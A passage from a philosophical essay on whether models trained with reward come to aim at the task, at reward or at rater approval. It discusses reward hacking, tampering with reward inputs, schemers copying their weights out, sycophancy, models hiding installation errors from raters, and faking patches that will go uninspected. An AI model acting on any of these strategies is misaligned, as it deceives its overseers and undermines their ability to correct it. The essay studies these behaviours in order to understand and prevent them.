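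Balthazar's main objection applies even when the stimulation varies. Suppose a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it lies next to a grey one that reflects half. Under 6 units of light, the eye receives 6 from the white surface and 3 from the grey. Under 3 units, it receives 3 and 1.5. A visual system that treats the brightest region as white produces the same experience both times. Each surface sends a different amount of light to the eye on the two occasions, but the light from the white surface is the brightest both times. This shared feature is a property of the light, not of the surface. The rule fails if 3 units fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey, because the eye then receives 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white.

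So a constancy mechanism can rely on a stand-in near the eye that is present every time. Balthazar argues that leading models of colour constancy rely on more complicated stand-ins of the same sort. Balthazar also draws on the chemistry of colour to argue that the naturalness condition doesn't save Schulte's account.

A favourable verdict could be a stand-in of this kind. A clean log, a balanced ledger, an approving comment and a count of one charge look different, but a capable assistant could recognise each as a sign that its patch will score well. If K responds to the favourable verdict, the verdict is always a nearer cause than the page, so the immediacy condition selects the verdict. We could tell whether K responds to the verdict or the page only from cases where the verdict is favourable and the page is still broken, like the grey surface under the brighter light.

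The table gives the content of K in two runs where double charges are the only task. In one run, the assistant always sees the same kind of test log before it submits. In the other, it sees evidence from the four graders in turn. Future reward appears only under Dretske's account, because Neander and Schulte require the content to be a cause of the signal, and the reward comes after it.

| Account | One grader | Four graders |
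|---|---|---|
| Neander | The page is mended, if the tests detect double charges | The page is mended, if each grader's evidence depends on it |
| Dretske | No definite answer | The page is mended, or a high score is coming if the score decides which new signs the assistant learns |
| Schulte | The log is clean, since this is the nearest constant cause | The page is mended, unless a favourable verdict counts as one natural cause |

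## Being shaped by reward and aiming at reward

Theories of animal content did not settle whether the coding assistant aims to fix the page or to get a high score. AI safety researchers have debated much the same question more directly, asking whether a model that learns from reward will come to want reward. Some of their disagreement comes from the phrase "maximises reward", which can mean that a model gets high reward, that reward selected it, or that it wants reward.

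Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a developer trains a second assistant only to copy the first one's patches. The copy scores as well as the original, although no reward changed its weights. If the developer then switches to a grader that scores patches by length, the original may do badly, but its training history is unchanged. A model with no reward training may also aim for a high score because of an instruction in its prompt, but fail to get one because it wrongly predicts what the grader rewards.

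A reward-seeker is a model that represents its grader or its reward and acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. Researchers disagree about whether training with reward tends to produce one.

### The goals in Butlin's account

Butlin gives the most direct argument from a history of reward to a goal. Butlin argues that a system whose learning was sensitive to the later effects of its outputs has goals of its own, in addition to the functions of its parts. We can attribute a goal to the system when it produces some outputs because similar outputs tend to bring greater reward over an episode.

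So Butlin's account assigns the goal of greater cumulative reward, as the constitutive reading does. But Butlin wasn't trying to choose between reward and the task. One of his main examples is a network that learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward, and in a game like that, getting a high score is the task.

Butlin also warns that his account doesn't explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habitual behaviour in animals. One of his examples is an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each situation, then takes the first step of the most rewarding sequence of actions it can find. Another is a network trained with the policy gradient, which needs no such tables and can become more likely to write good patches without ever estimating how much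 reward they will get. Both can have goals in Butlin's sense, but R-Max is much closer to wanting reward.

On Butlin's account, the copied assistant has no goals, because nothing in its training depended on the effects of its outputs. Yet it writes the same patches as the original. Whether a system has goals in Butlin's sense depends on where its behaviour came from, so the definition doesn't settle whether the assistant would leave the page broken to get a higher score.

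### Turner's pizza and the rubbish robot

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses that choice to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. For the coding assistant, the choice might be between leaving the shop broken with a recorded score of 1 and fixing it with a recorded score of 0. The definition depends only on choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward at all, whereas a reward-seeker has to represent its reward or its grader.

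Turner expects trained agents to fail this test, because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it but doesn't create thoughts about reward. Suppose someone goes out for pizza and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby, that it is time to take out a wallet, and that the slice is close enough to bite. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, and Turner accepts that this is one way to become a reward optimiser.

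Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot learns to look for rubbish. If it later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it has no obvious motive to press it, because its training has never strengthened a thought about pressing buttons. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

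Turner argues that selecting agents for getting high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and we mostly want other things. Training also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

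This is the underdetermination argument again. It blocks the inference from "selected by reward" to "wants reward", but it equally blocks the inference to "wants the task". Turner's prediction that reward won't be the main aim therefore also relies on the claim that the agent is already thinking about rubbish, and not about reward, when the reward arrives. That is plausible for a robot that starts from nothing, but less so for a language model that has already read about tests and rewards, and Turner says he hasn't analysed how this kind of pretraining affects his argument. He also grants that if an agent trains on many tasks, from mazes to sonnets, every task could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen its maze-solving.

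People are a difficult case too. Turner guesses in a footnote that most of us, unless we were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and he expects intelligent agents to care about reward weakly, as a secondary aim.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but Turner objects that the guarantees hold under conditions no real agent meets. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If taking cocaine on the far side of the world would be hugely rewarding, that value eventually reaches your current situation, and you travel there to take it. A real learner, however, never tries most of the actions available to it, so training can't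 strengthen them.

Turner's essay suggests that its main lessons probably hold in general, but a note he added in September 2023 limits it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a model of how the world responds. The narrower version is easier to defend. R-Max, for example, learns a model of the world and uses it to look for reward, so if its tables showed that editing the scoring program earned more reward than fixing bugs, it would edit the scoring program. The narrower version still covers the coding assistant, which is trained with a model-free policy gradient method.

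### Habits that amount to planning

Restricting Turner's argument to model-free methods protects it less than it seems to. A model-free method can train a network that itself models the world and plans, just as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do.

For example, suppose a slot machine has two arms, only the left one pays out, and a simple network with no input learns to pull left. If the payout moves to the right arm after training, the network keeps pulling left and earns nothing. It has learned a habit, as Turner would expect. Suppose we instead give the network a memory, feed it the payout after each pull, and train it by the same method on many machines where the paying arm sometimes changes. This network can switch arms after a run of failures, even with its weights frozen.

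Suppose the better arm pays on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent, and the chance that the arms have swapped starts at 1 per cent. A failure on the usual arm is four times as likely if the arms have swapped as if they haven't. After three failures in a row the chance of a swap is about 39 per cent, and after four it is about 72 per cent, so the network should change arms after the fourth. A network that has learned to do this behaves as though it were estimating where the reward is and pursuing it, even though the training algorithm only made some pulls more likely than others.

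This shows that model-free training can produce more than fixed habits. It doesn't show that the network would pass Turner's test, because getting payouts is the only task the slot machine involves, so the network has no other task to give up for reward. The network also receives its payouts as input, whereas the coding assistant receives a score only if the developers put an earlier one in the prompt. Even then, we would need to find out whether the assistant treats that score as a sign that the page is broken or as the thing to raise.

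### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced planner would aim at the reward itself. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and an agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the "distal" hypothesis, or the number the camera sees, which he calls the "proximal" one. He took the terms from the philosophical problem about the frog.

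The agent can separate them by slipping a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper. From then on the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees, and to make sure that nobody can stop it. The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including about where its reward comes from.
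2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias towards the remote hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. If the agent has many possible actions, and no theoretical argument rules out taking control of its reward, then some course of action probably achieves it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one, such as us, in any contest it can win.

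An invented example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 units of reward a day, while holding up a card with a 1 on it would earn 1 a day if the near hypothesis is right. The agent gives that hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and testing it would mean giving up 1 unit of reward in total. Over 1,000 days, the expected gain from finding out is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, so the agent should run the test. Over five days the expected gain is only 0.2, so it shouldn't. This is why Cohen exempts agents that care only about the next few rewards. If the agent gave the near hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, the expected gain would be only 0.0004 even over 1,000 days.

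Cohen thinks a chess program is in that last position. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game, so the program would never give the second much weight. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so a hypothesis that involves them adds little complexity. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he doesn't expect ordinary progress in the field to produce one.

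The developers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, perhaps by pressing a button that marks a reward as false. Cohen replies that the near hypothesis still fits the evidence if it defines reward as the number the camera sees when nobody has pressed the button. This condition makes the hypothesis a little more complicated, and he leaves open whether enough such corrections could make an agent ignore it.

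The experiment with the paper, however, is bound to favour a nearer link, because the agent is asking what makes the number arrive and any interference along the way counts as evidence for a nearer cause. When a scientist projects a fly-shaped image into a frog's eye, we are inclined to say that the frog is mistaken, because there is no fly. When the paper covers the box, Cohen's agent concludes instead that its remote hypothesis was mistaken, because the number that reached it came from the paper. An agent that treated reward as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, would conclude that the paper was blocking its view of the box. The argument therefore describes what a capable agent would do if it already took the incoming number as the thing to maximise. Turner questions whether training produces agents like that, since a person can know exactly what a drug would do to their brain's reward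 circuits and still refuse to take it.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to Turner's view with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent must use its first attempts to find out what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can then tamper with whatever it observes. Cohen also doubts that anything could collect far more reward than a person across many kinds of task without trying to. He considers "the program wants to win at chess" and "the program believes reward comes from winning at chess" to be two descriptions of the same thing.

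Those descriptions would stop being equivalent if, for example, reward came from losing. A program that aimed at reward would then learn to lose, while one that aimed to win would keep winning until training changed it. The video-game example is stronger, but it depends on an agent that has to discover its goal from a score. The coding assistant usually reads its goal in a bug report. It may have to work out what the report's author wants, but the shop's code is more useful for that than a reward that arrives after the work is done.

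### Which motives keep themselves in place

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, examines which motives training would favour, without assuming that reward must be one of them. Its example is a coding agent very like ours, whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. In the post, a motive for X is a pattern in the model that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. Training selects a motive if it increases that motive's influence over what the model does.

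The post sets this out as a causal graph. The agent's actions affect which tests pass, including any faulty tests, and how the reward model scores the work. The tests and the score determine the reward, which determines how much influence the motive behind those actions will have once the developers deploy the model. That influence has further effects, which might include many paperclips if the motive is to make paperclips. To judge how fit a motive is, we find its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would increase the motive's influence.

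| What the motive is for | Place on the graph | Does pursuing it preserve the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the correct tests | A cause of reward | Partly, since faulty tests and the reward model offer more |
| High reward | The last step before influence | Yes |
| A high number in the log files | A side effect of what causes reward | Yes, unless the agent can edit the log directly |
| Influence after training | The selection itself | Yes |
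| Paperclips in the distant future | An effect of influence | Yes, if the agent plans well and has no better route |

Suppose the system writes each reward to a log file, and the agent wants the logged number to be high. If the agent can raise that number only by passing more tests, it will pass more tests, which raises the real reward, and training will strengthen the motive. If it finds a way to edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, the number will rise but training won't strengthen the motive. The post's summary is that seeking correlates of being selected is selected for. The correlation has to hold even when the agent tries to exploit it, so how strongly training favors such a motive depends on what the agent is able to do.

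This is a problem for the first premise of the underdetermination argument, that a policy's target depends on what training selected its behaviour for. The number in the log accompanies the reward but, like the heart's thumping, contributes nothing to selection, so by Sober's standard training never selected anything for raising it. A policy could still aim to raise the number, and do well in training because of that aim. If we insisted, as Millikan does about the kimu, that the policy's real aim is whatever helped to preserve it, we would predict the wrong behaviour once the agent learned to edit the log.

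The behavioural selection model doesn't supply a theory of content. It uses motives to predict what a trained model will do, without claiming that any part of the network looks like a motive. A footnote adds that we could describe any behaviour this way, by giving the model a motive for each action it takes. Such a motive could never go unsatisfied, so it lacks the standard of failure that philosophers want an aim to have.

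### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

A perfectly fit motive is one that leads to the behaviour training favours most. The post describes three families of them. Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something that comes just before it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would bring about, such as paperclips, and pursue reward as a means to that end. Kludges are mixtures of local motives that together lead to the same behaviour.

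Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides up the first family. One model might want reward for the whole episode. Another might care only about the action it is now taking, and so about the quantity that strengthens that action in basic policy-gradient training. This is the return, the sum of the rewards from that moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, as in the coding assistant's training, the return at every step equals the reward for the episode and the two models behave alike. If the assistant got a separate reward for each step, the two models could behave differently. Suppose that at the second step it could either earn 1 more for its current edit or tamper with the record of the first step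 and add 2 to that step's reward. A model aiming at reward for the episode would tamper with the record, while one aiming at return on its current action would make the edit, because that return doesn't include the first step's reward.

A third kind of fitness-seeker wants influence over the finished model, even if it must give up reward to get it. Developers could in principle distinguish it from a model that wants reward by using what both posts call an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward accepts, while one that wants influence refuses because accepting would show the developers what to remove. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research points out that training a model on such tests may just teach it to disbelieve them.

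Both posts say it is ambiguous what a model that wants reward would do after training, when there may be no reward to get. Such a model might act on the chance that it is still in training, and so keep behaving as though someone were scoring it.

A schemer behaves like a fitness-seeker as long as reward and influence serve its long-term goal. During training it also counts as a reward-seeker, because its beliefs about what earns reward guide its actions, even though reward isn't its final goal. If it found a better way to reach that goal, such as copying its own weights out of the company, it might sacrifice some fitness to do so. Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "get reward, but only while it helps". If training never requires the model to apply that condition, the condition may fade, leaving a model that simply aims at reward.

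If developers use only a handful of graders, a model might be able to earn the maximum reward with a separate motive for each, rather than a single aim. The coding assistant could aim to pass the tests when there are tests, and to make its note sound thorough when there is a reward model. Some of the motives might only be rules about actions, such as always closing a bracket. This is close to Turner's picture of reward building up many local habits. However, such a mixture has no motive suited to a new kind of task. If the model can still work out what would score well there, training will strengthen whatever general motive uses that knowledge.

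### When the grader is wrong

The intended motive belongs to one of these families only if the grader is accurate. Suppose the developers want the assistant to follow instructions, but one test accepts only the wrong total for an order. The assistant can then pass the test only by writing in the wrong total, which goes against its instructions. To protect the intended motive, developers can repair the grader or change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that earns reward. The intended motive may also survive if a small set of local exceptions covers the cases in which the grader errs.

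A model can still end up with a less fit motive, because training never optimises behaviour completely. The post compares this to Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis's final probability depends on its initial probability as well as the evidence. In the 1,000-episode example, suppose that 90 per cent of the model's behaviour initially aims at the task, 9 per cent comes from a mixture that fixes bugs with 30 local exceptions, and 1 per cent aims at reward. After 100 rounds, the mixture accounts for about 63 per cent of behaviour, the task for 30 per cent and reward for 7 per cent. When the starting shares were equal, aiming at reward did far better than aiming at the task.

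Nobody knows the real starting shares, and the considerations in the post favour different motives. Pretraining on human text and a clear statement of what the developers want could both favour the intended motive. Simplicity may favour a single aim that covers every situation, which helps fitness-seekers and schemers. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, and any of those goals could produce a schemer. Speed counts against schemers, who have to reason from a distant goal to the next test, and may favour local habits over both schemers and fitness-seekers. The post doesn't combine these considerations into an estimate, and I doubt that doing so would give a number anyone should trust.

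If developers also run honest tests and discard the models that accept the offer, a model that wants reward is no longer perfectly fit. The same tests might favour models with the intended motive, or schemers that know how to pass them. The order of events in training could also matter. A model that tried a crude cheat early and scored badly may never try the subtle version that would have worked, and the post notes that a single graph of one episode can't represent such a history.

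An update can also change what a model believes without changing its motive. Suppose an assistant that wants to do what its developers want meets the test that expects the wrong total. An honest repair scores 0, while a patch that writes in the expected answer scores 1. Training might make the assistant want to write in expected answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that training might instead make it believe that this is what the developers wanted. Its patches would look the same in either case for the rest of training. An assistant that only held a false belief would stop once the developers convinced it that they didn't want answers written in, while one whose motive had changed would continue.

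## Rater approval as a target of its own

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, say the object was a ball and that the raters sometimes believed the hand was holding it.

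The developers wanted the hand to hold the ball. The raters saw an image in which the hand covered the ball, mistook this for a grasp and approved. A reward model trained on their choices gave that position a high reward. The raters were like a frog with a fly-shaped image projected into its eye, because their approval was about a grasp that had not happened. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

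This doesn't show that the policy aimed at approval. A policy that had only learned to put the hand at a certain point in front of the ball would have moved the same way, without representing raters. The raters' mistake explains why training strengthened the behaviour, just as the snorf explain why kimu climb hills.

### Four kinds of approval

"Approval" can mean what a rater feels about an output, what the rater records, what a reward model predicts, or what the rater would think after inspecting everything. Each can differ from both the reward and the intended task.

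Felt approval is the rater's own opinion. Suppose a programmer who grades the coding assistant directly thinks a broken patch is excellent but gives it a low reward by clicking the wrong button. The programmer approved of the patch, even though the reward was low and the shop still charges customers twice.

Recorded approval is the click itself. A customer might click thumbs-up on the assistant's cheerful note before reloading the payment page. If the tests then fail, the total reward is low and the bug remains, but the thumbs-up stays on record. Something similar happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but trials with a small number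 of users looked good, so the company released it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check.

Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate, and it may not match any person's judgment. The reward model may score a confident note highly even if the patch fails every test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits systematic biases in reward models and conceals this. A network can therefore pursue predicted approval, but developers deliberately trained this one to do so, so it is little evidence of what ordinary training produces.

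Informed approval is the approval the rater would give after a full inspection. It is usually closest to the intended task, but the two can differ. Suppose the double charge comes from the card company's software, which the assistant can't change. If the assistant reports this, a programmer who had checked everything would approve, even though the tests still fail and customers still pay twice.

Knowing that an assistant aims at approval is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. An assistant that aimed at felt approval might flatter its raters, and one that aimed at recorded approval might alter the record of their clicks. One that aimed at predicted approval would look for quirks in the reward model, and one that aimed at informed approval would point out faults that the raters had missed.

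### Feedback follows what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal model of raters who can't see everything. An episode is a sequence of states $s$, and its true return $G(s)$ is how good it really was by the rater's standards. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log. Several episodes can produce the same observation, so the rater has a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each episode $s'$ that might have occurred. The observed return is the average under that belief:

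$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

When raters compare two episodes, their choices depend on the difference between the observed returns, not the true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given episode always produces the same observation, ordinary training on enough of these comparisons recovers the observed return $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the rater.

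In the paper's example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can install CUDA normally or add a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. In the table, the penalty for hiding an error is 1, and the rater considers these two explanations equally likely.

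| What happened | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed and the log showed the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA installed correctly | 11 | 11 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If the installation works half the time, the normal method has an average return of 3.5, both in fact and in the rater's estimate. Hiding errors has a true average of 3 but looks like 4.5 to the rater, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these numbers, training stops favouring hiding errors once the rater thinks a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure.

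However, a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the rater puts that chance at 90 per cent, and the installation works only one time in ten. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater now values at −4.4, while openly attempting the installation returns −2.5 on average. Training therefore favours the attempt, despite its lower true return, because it leaves a clearer record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up true return to avoid looking worse than it is.

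Lang and Forré extend the model to raters who think about features of an output instead of whole episodes. The true return is the sum of the features' strengths, each weighted by how much the rater values that feature. The feedback is calculated with the same weights, but with the strengths the rater believes are there. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a security hole is worth −5. Valid code with a hole then has a true return of −3, but a rater who misses the hole gives it 2.

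Developers who knew what the rater believed could correct for the mistake by crediting the 2 to valid code without a hole, and approval of the robot hand to grasping. They would then be treating approval as evidence about the task, much as de Font-Reaulx treats reward as evidence of value. But if the rater never notices a hole, the feedback would be the same even if holes were worth +5, so it can't show that the rater dislikes holes. In Lang and Forré's example, adding one piece of code with a hole that the rater notices removes the ambiguity.

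### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or please them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement, is the most studied sign that models might aim at approval. Researchers have disagreed about whether training on human feedback causes it. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large models agreed with users' stated opinions before any such training, and that the training neither increased nor reduced the tendency.

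Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim shifted the model's probabilities. A claim changes the answer only if the shift is larger than the original answer's lead. Later training made the leads much larger, so finished models could change fewer answers even when the claim shifted their probabilities just as much.

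Yao and colleagues conclude that two kinds of behaviour had been confused. Even models trained only on text gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Giving more weight to the more reliable source could be a reasonable way to find the right answer, so it is weak evidence that a model is trying to please.

Giving in to an objection is more suspicious. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers. Models with later training abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. When the user instead replied with a specific wrong answer, the models with later training adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had known. The same claim changed only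 12 to 52 per cent of their answers when it was included with the original question. For several models, how firmly they held the answer made almost no difference, which is hard to explain if they were treating the user's reply as evidence.

Reward for approval can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after learning to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage of training. Most of the models were small, and they answered without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to the best current assistants.

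Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked at what reward models favour. In the idealised training they analyse, the probability of each response changes according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing responses always score one point more than correcting ones. With $\beta=1$, it will agree about 54 per cent of the time after training. If it never agreed before, training has nothing to amplify.

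Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that gives correction higher scores on average, because the model learns from the strength of each preference, measured in log-odds. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time in nine of ten pairs, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.09, so the correcting responses score slightly higher on average.

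Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. Selecting for predicted approval can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on the question.

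A model can also be polite without endorsing a false belief. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately for this reason.

### Convincing without being correct

An assistant can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early experiment with models of about 7 billion weights. The models did two tasks: answering questions about long passages, with arguments for their answers, and writing short programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid people to judge outputs from before and after reward training, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

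| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the reward measured only whether a program passed two tests, which were chosen to resemble the checks that people usually make. It did not use raters' opinions. After training, correctness barely changed, but people approved of more programs. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that the judges wrote.

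The results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The question-answering code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to find the answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, so it has little to learn except how to persuade. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference version with a newer model and the bugs fixed, and correctness improved greatly. They didn't rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Whether a model acts on that incentive seems to depend on how easily it can learn to do the task.

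### Does the model inherit the rater's aim?

A rater usually approves of a patch because it seems to work. The approval is then about the patch, and it is mistaken if the patch doesn't work. If we extend Millikan's theory to raters, it gives the same result, by the reasoning that let a reward of 1 mean "this did the task". It can seem to follow that a model trained on approval will aim at good work too:

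1. Raters approve of outputs that seem to them to do the task.
2. Training on approval makes a model produce outputs that raters approve of.
3. The model therefore aims at doing the task.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can seek a judgement without caring about the thing being judged, like the learner driver who only wants the licence. An apprentice carpenter, by contrast, may learn entirely from a master's praise and come to care about making sound chairs. That apprentice would mend a crack the master had overlooked, which someone who cared only about praise would leave.

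To tell whether an assistant aims at approval or at the task, we would need to know what it does when it knows that its rater has made a mistake. The models that Yao and colleagues tested often dropped correct answers that they held firmly, which looks more like aiming at approval. But a model might also do this because it has learned to treat a user's objection as an instruction to give a different answer.

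Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreeable answers. Some raters may share the user's false belief, so they reward a false answer while trying to reward a true one. A model that inherited their aim would give the true answer and lose reward. Other raters may know that the user is wrong but choose the kinder response. A model that inherited their aim would try to comfort people, which may not be what the developers intended.

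### Approval as a good thing to aim at

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 account of the robot hand, has argued that approval could be a safer target than a goal. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent aims at informed approval: it considers its possible actions and picks the one its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". A robot hand that worked this way would not stop in front of the ball, because an operator who knew where the hand was would not approve.

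Christiano contrasts this design with an agent that pursues an outcome. If such an agent is capable and its developers give it a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. An approval-directed agent will probably just do careless work if a bored operator rates its actions carelessly. It also has no reason to influence the ratings, because it acts on its prediction of what the operator would say and isn't trying to bring about a high rating.

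The design limits the agent to actions whose merits the operator can recognise. In chess, for example, it would play the moves the operator thought were good, even if it knew better ones. The operator also has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes the operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. The operator could prevent this by rating a safe detour 0.995 even when the bridge would have held.

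Critics doubt that the design removes the incentive to mislead. One objected that an agent searching through enough actions would find one whose description brainwashed the operator into approving it. Defenders reply that the operator should be more capable than the process that proposes actions, and should judge single steps instead of long plans. Another critic pointed out that the agent would still have to learn what counts as careful reflection. Christiano also worries that long reflection might change what the operator cares about.

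It is also unclear how to train such an agent. Christiano at first doubted that developers could produce one by selecting systems for their behaviour alone, but later decided that they probably could. But raters record the approval they feel at the time, and informed approval affects training only when somebody carries out the inspection. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap ratings with some expensive ones based on full information.

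Suppose raters glance at most of the coding assistant's patches and fully inspect one in twenty, scoring each patch 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Fake repairs that always pass a glance and always fail an inspection average 0.95. Honest repairs that work nine times out of ten average 0.90, because the assistant admits the failures and they score 0. Training would favour the fakes unless raters inspected at least one patch in ten. If the assistant could tell which patches raters would inspect, it could repair those honestly and fake the rest, and it would outscore the honest assistant unless raters inspected every patch.

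## Experiments that set reward, approval and task against each other

A patch that fixes the payment page, reads well to programmers and earns a reward of 1 fits all three targets, so more patches like it won't show which one the model aims at. An experimenter can separate the targets by building a situation in which they call for different outputs and seeing which output the model produces. The experimenter can also keep the situation the same and change what the model believes about it. If the coding assistant writes different code after learning that its grader has different preferences, then its beliefs about the grader were guiding it. This second method wouldn't work on a frog, because a frog presumably has no beliefs about its retina.

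### The coin at the end of the level

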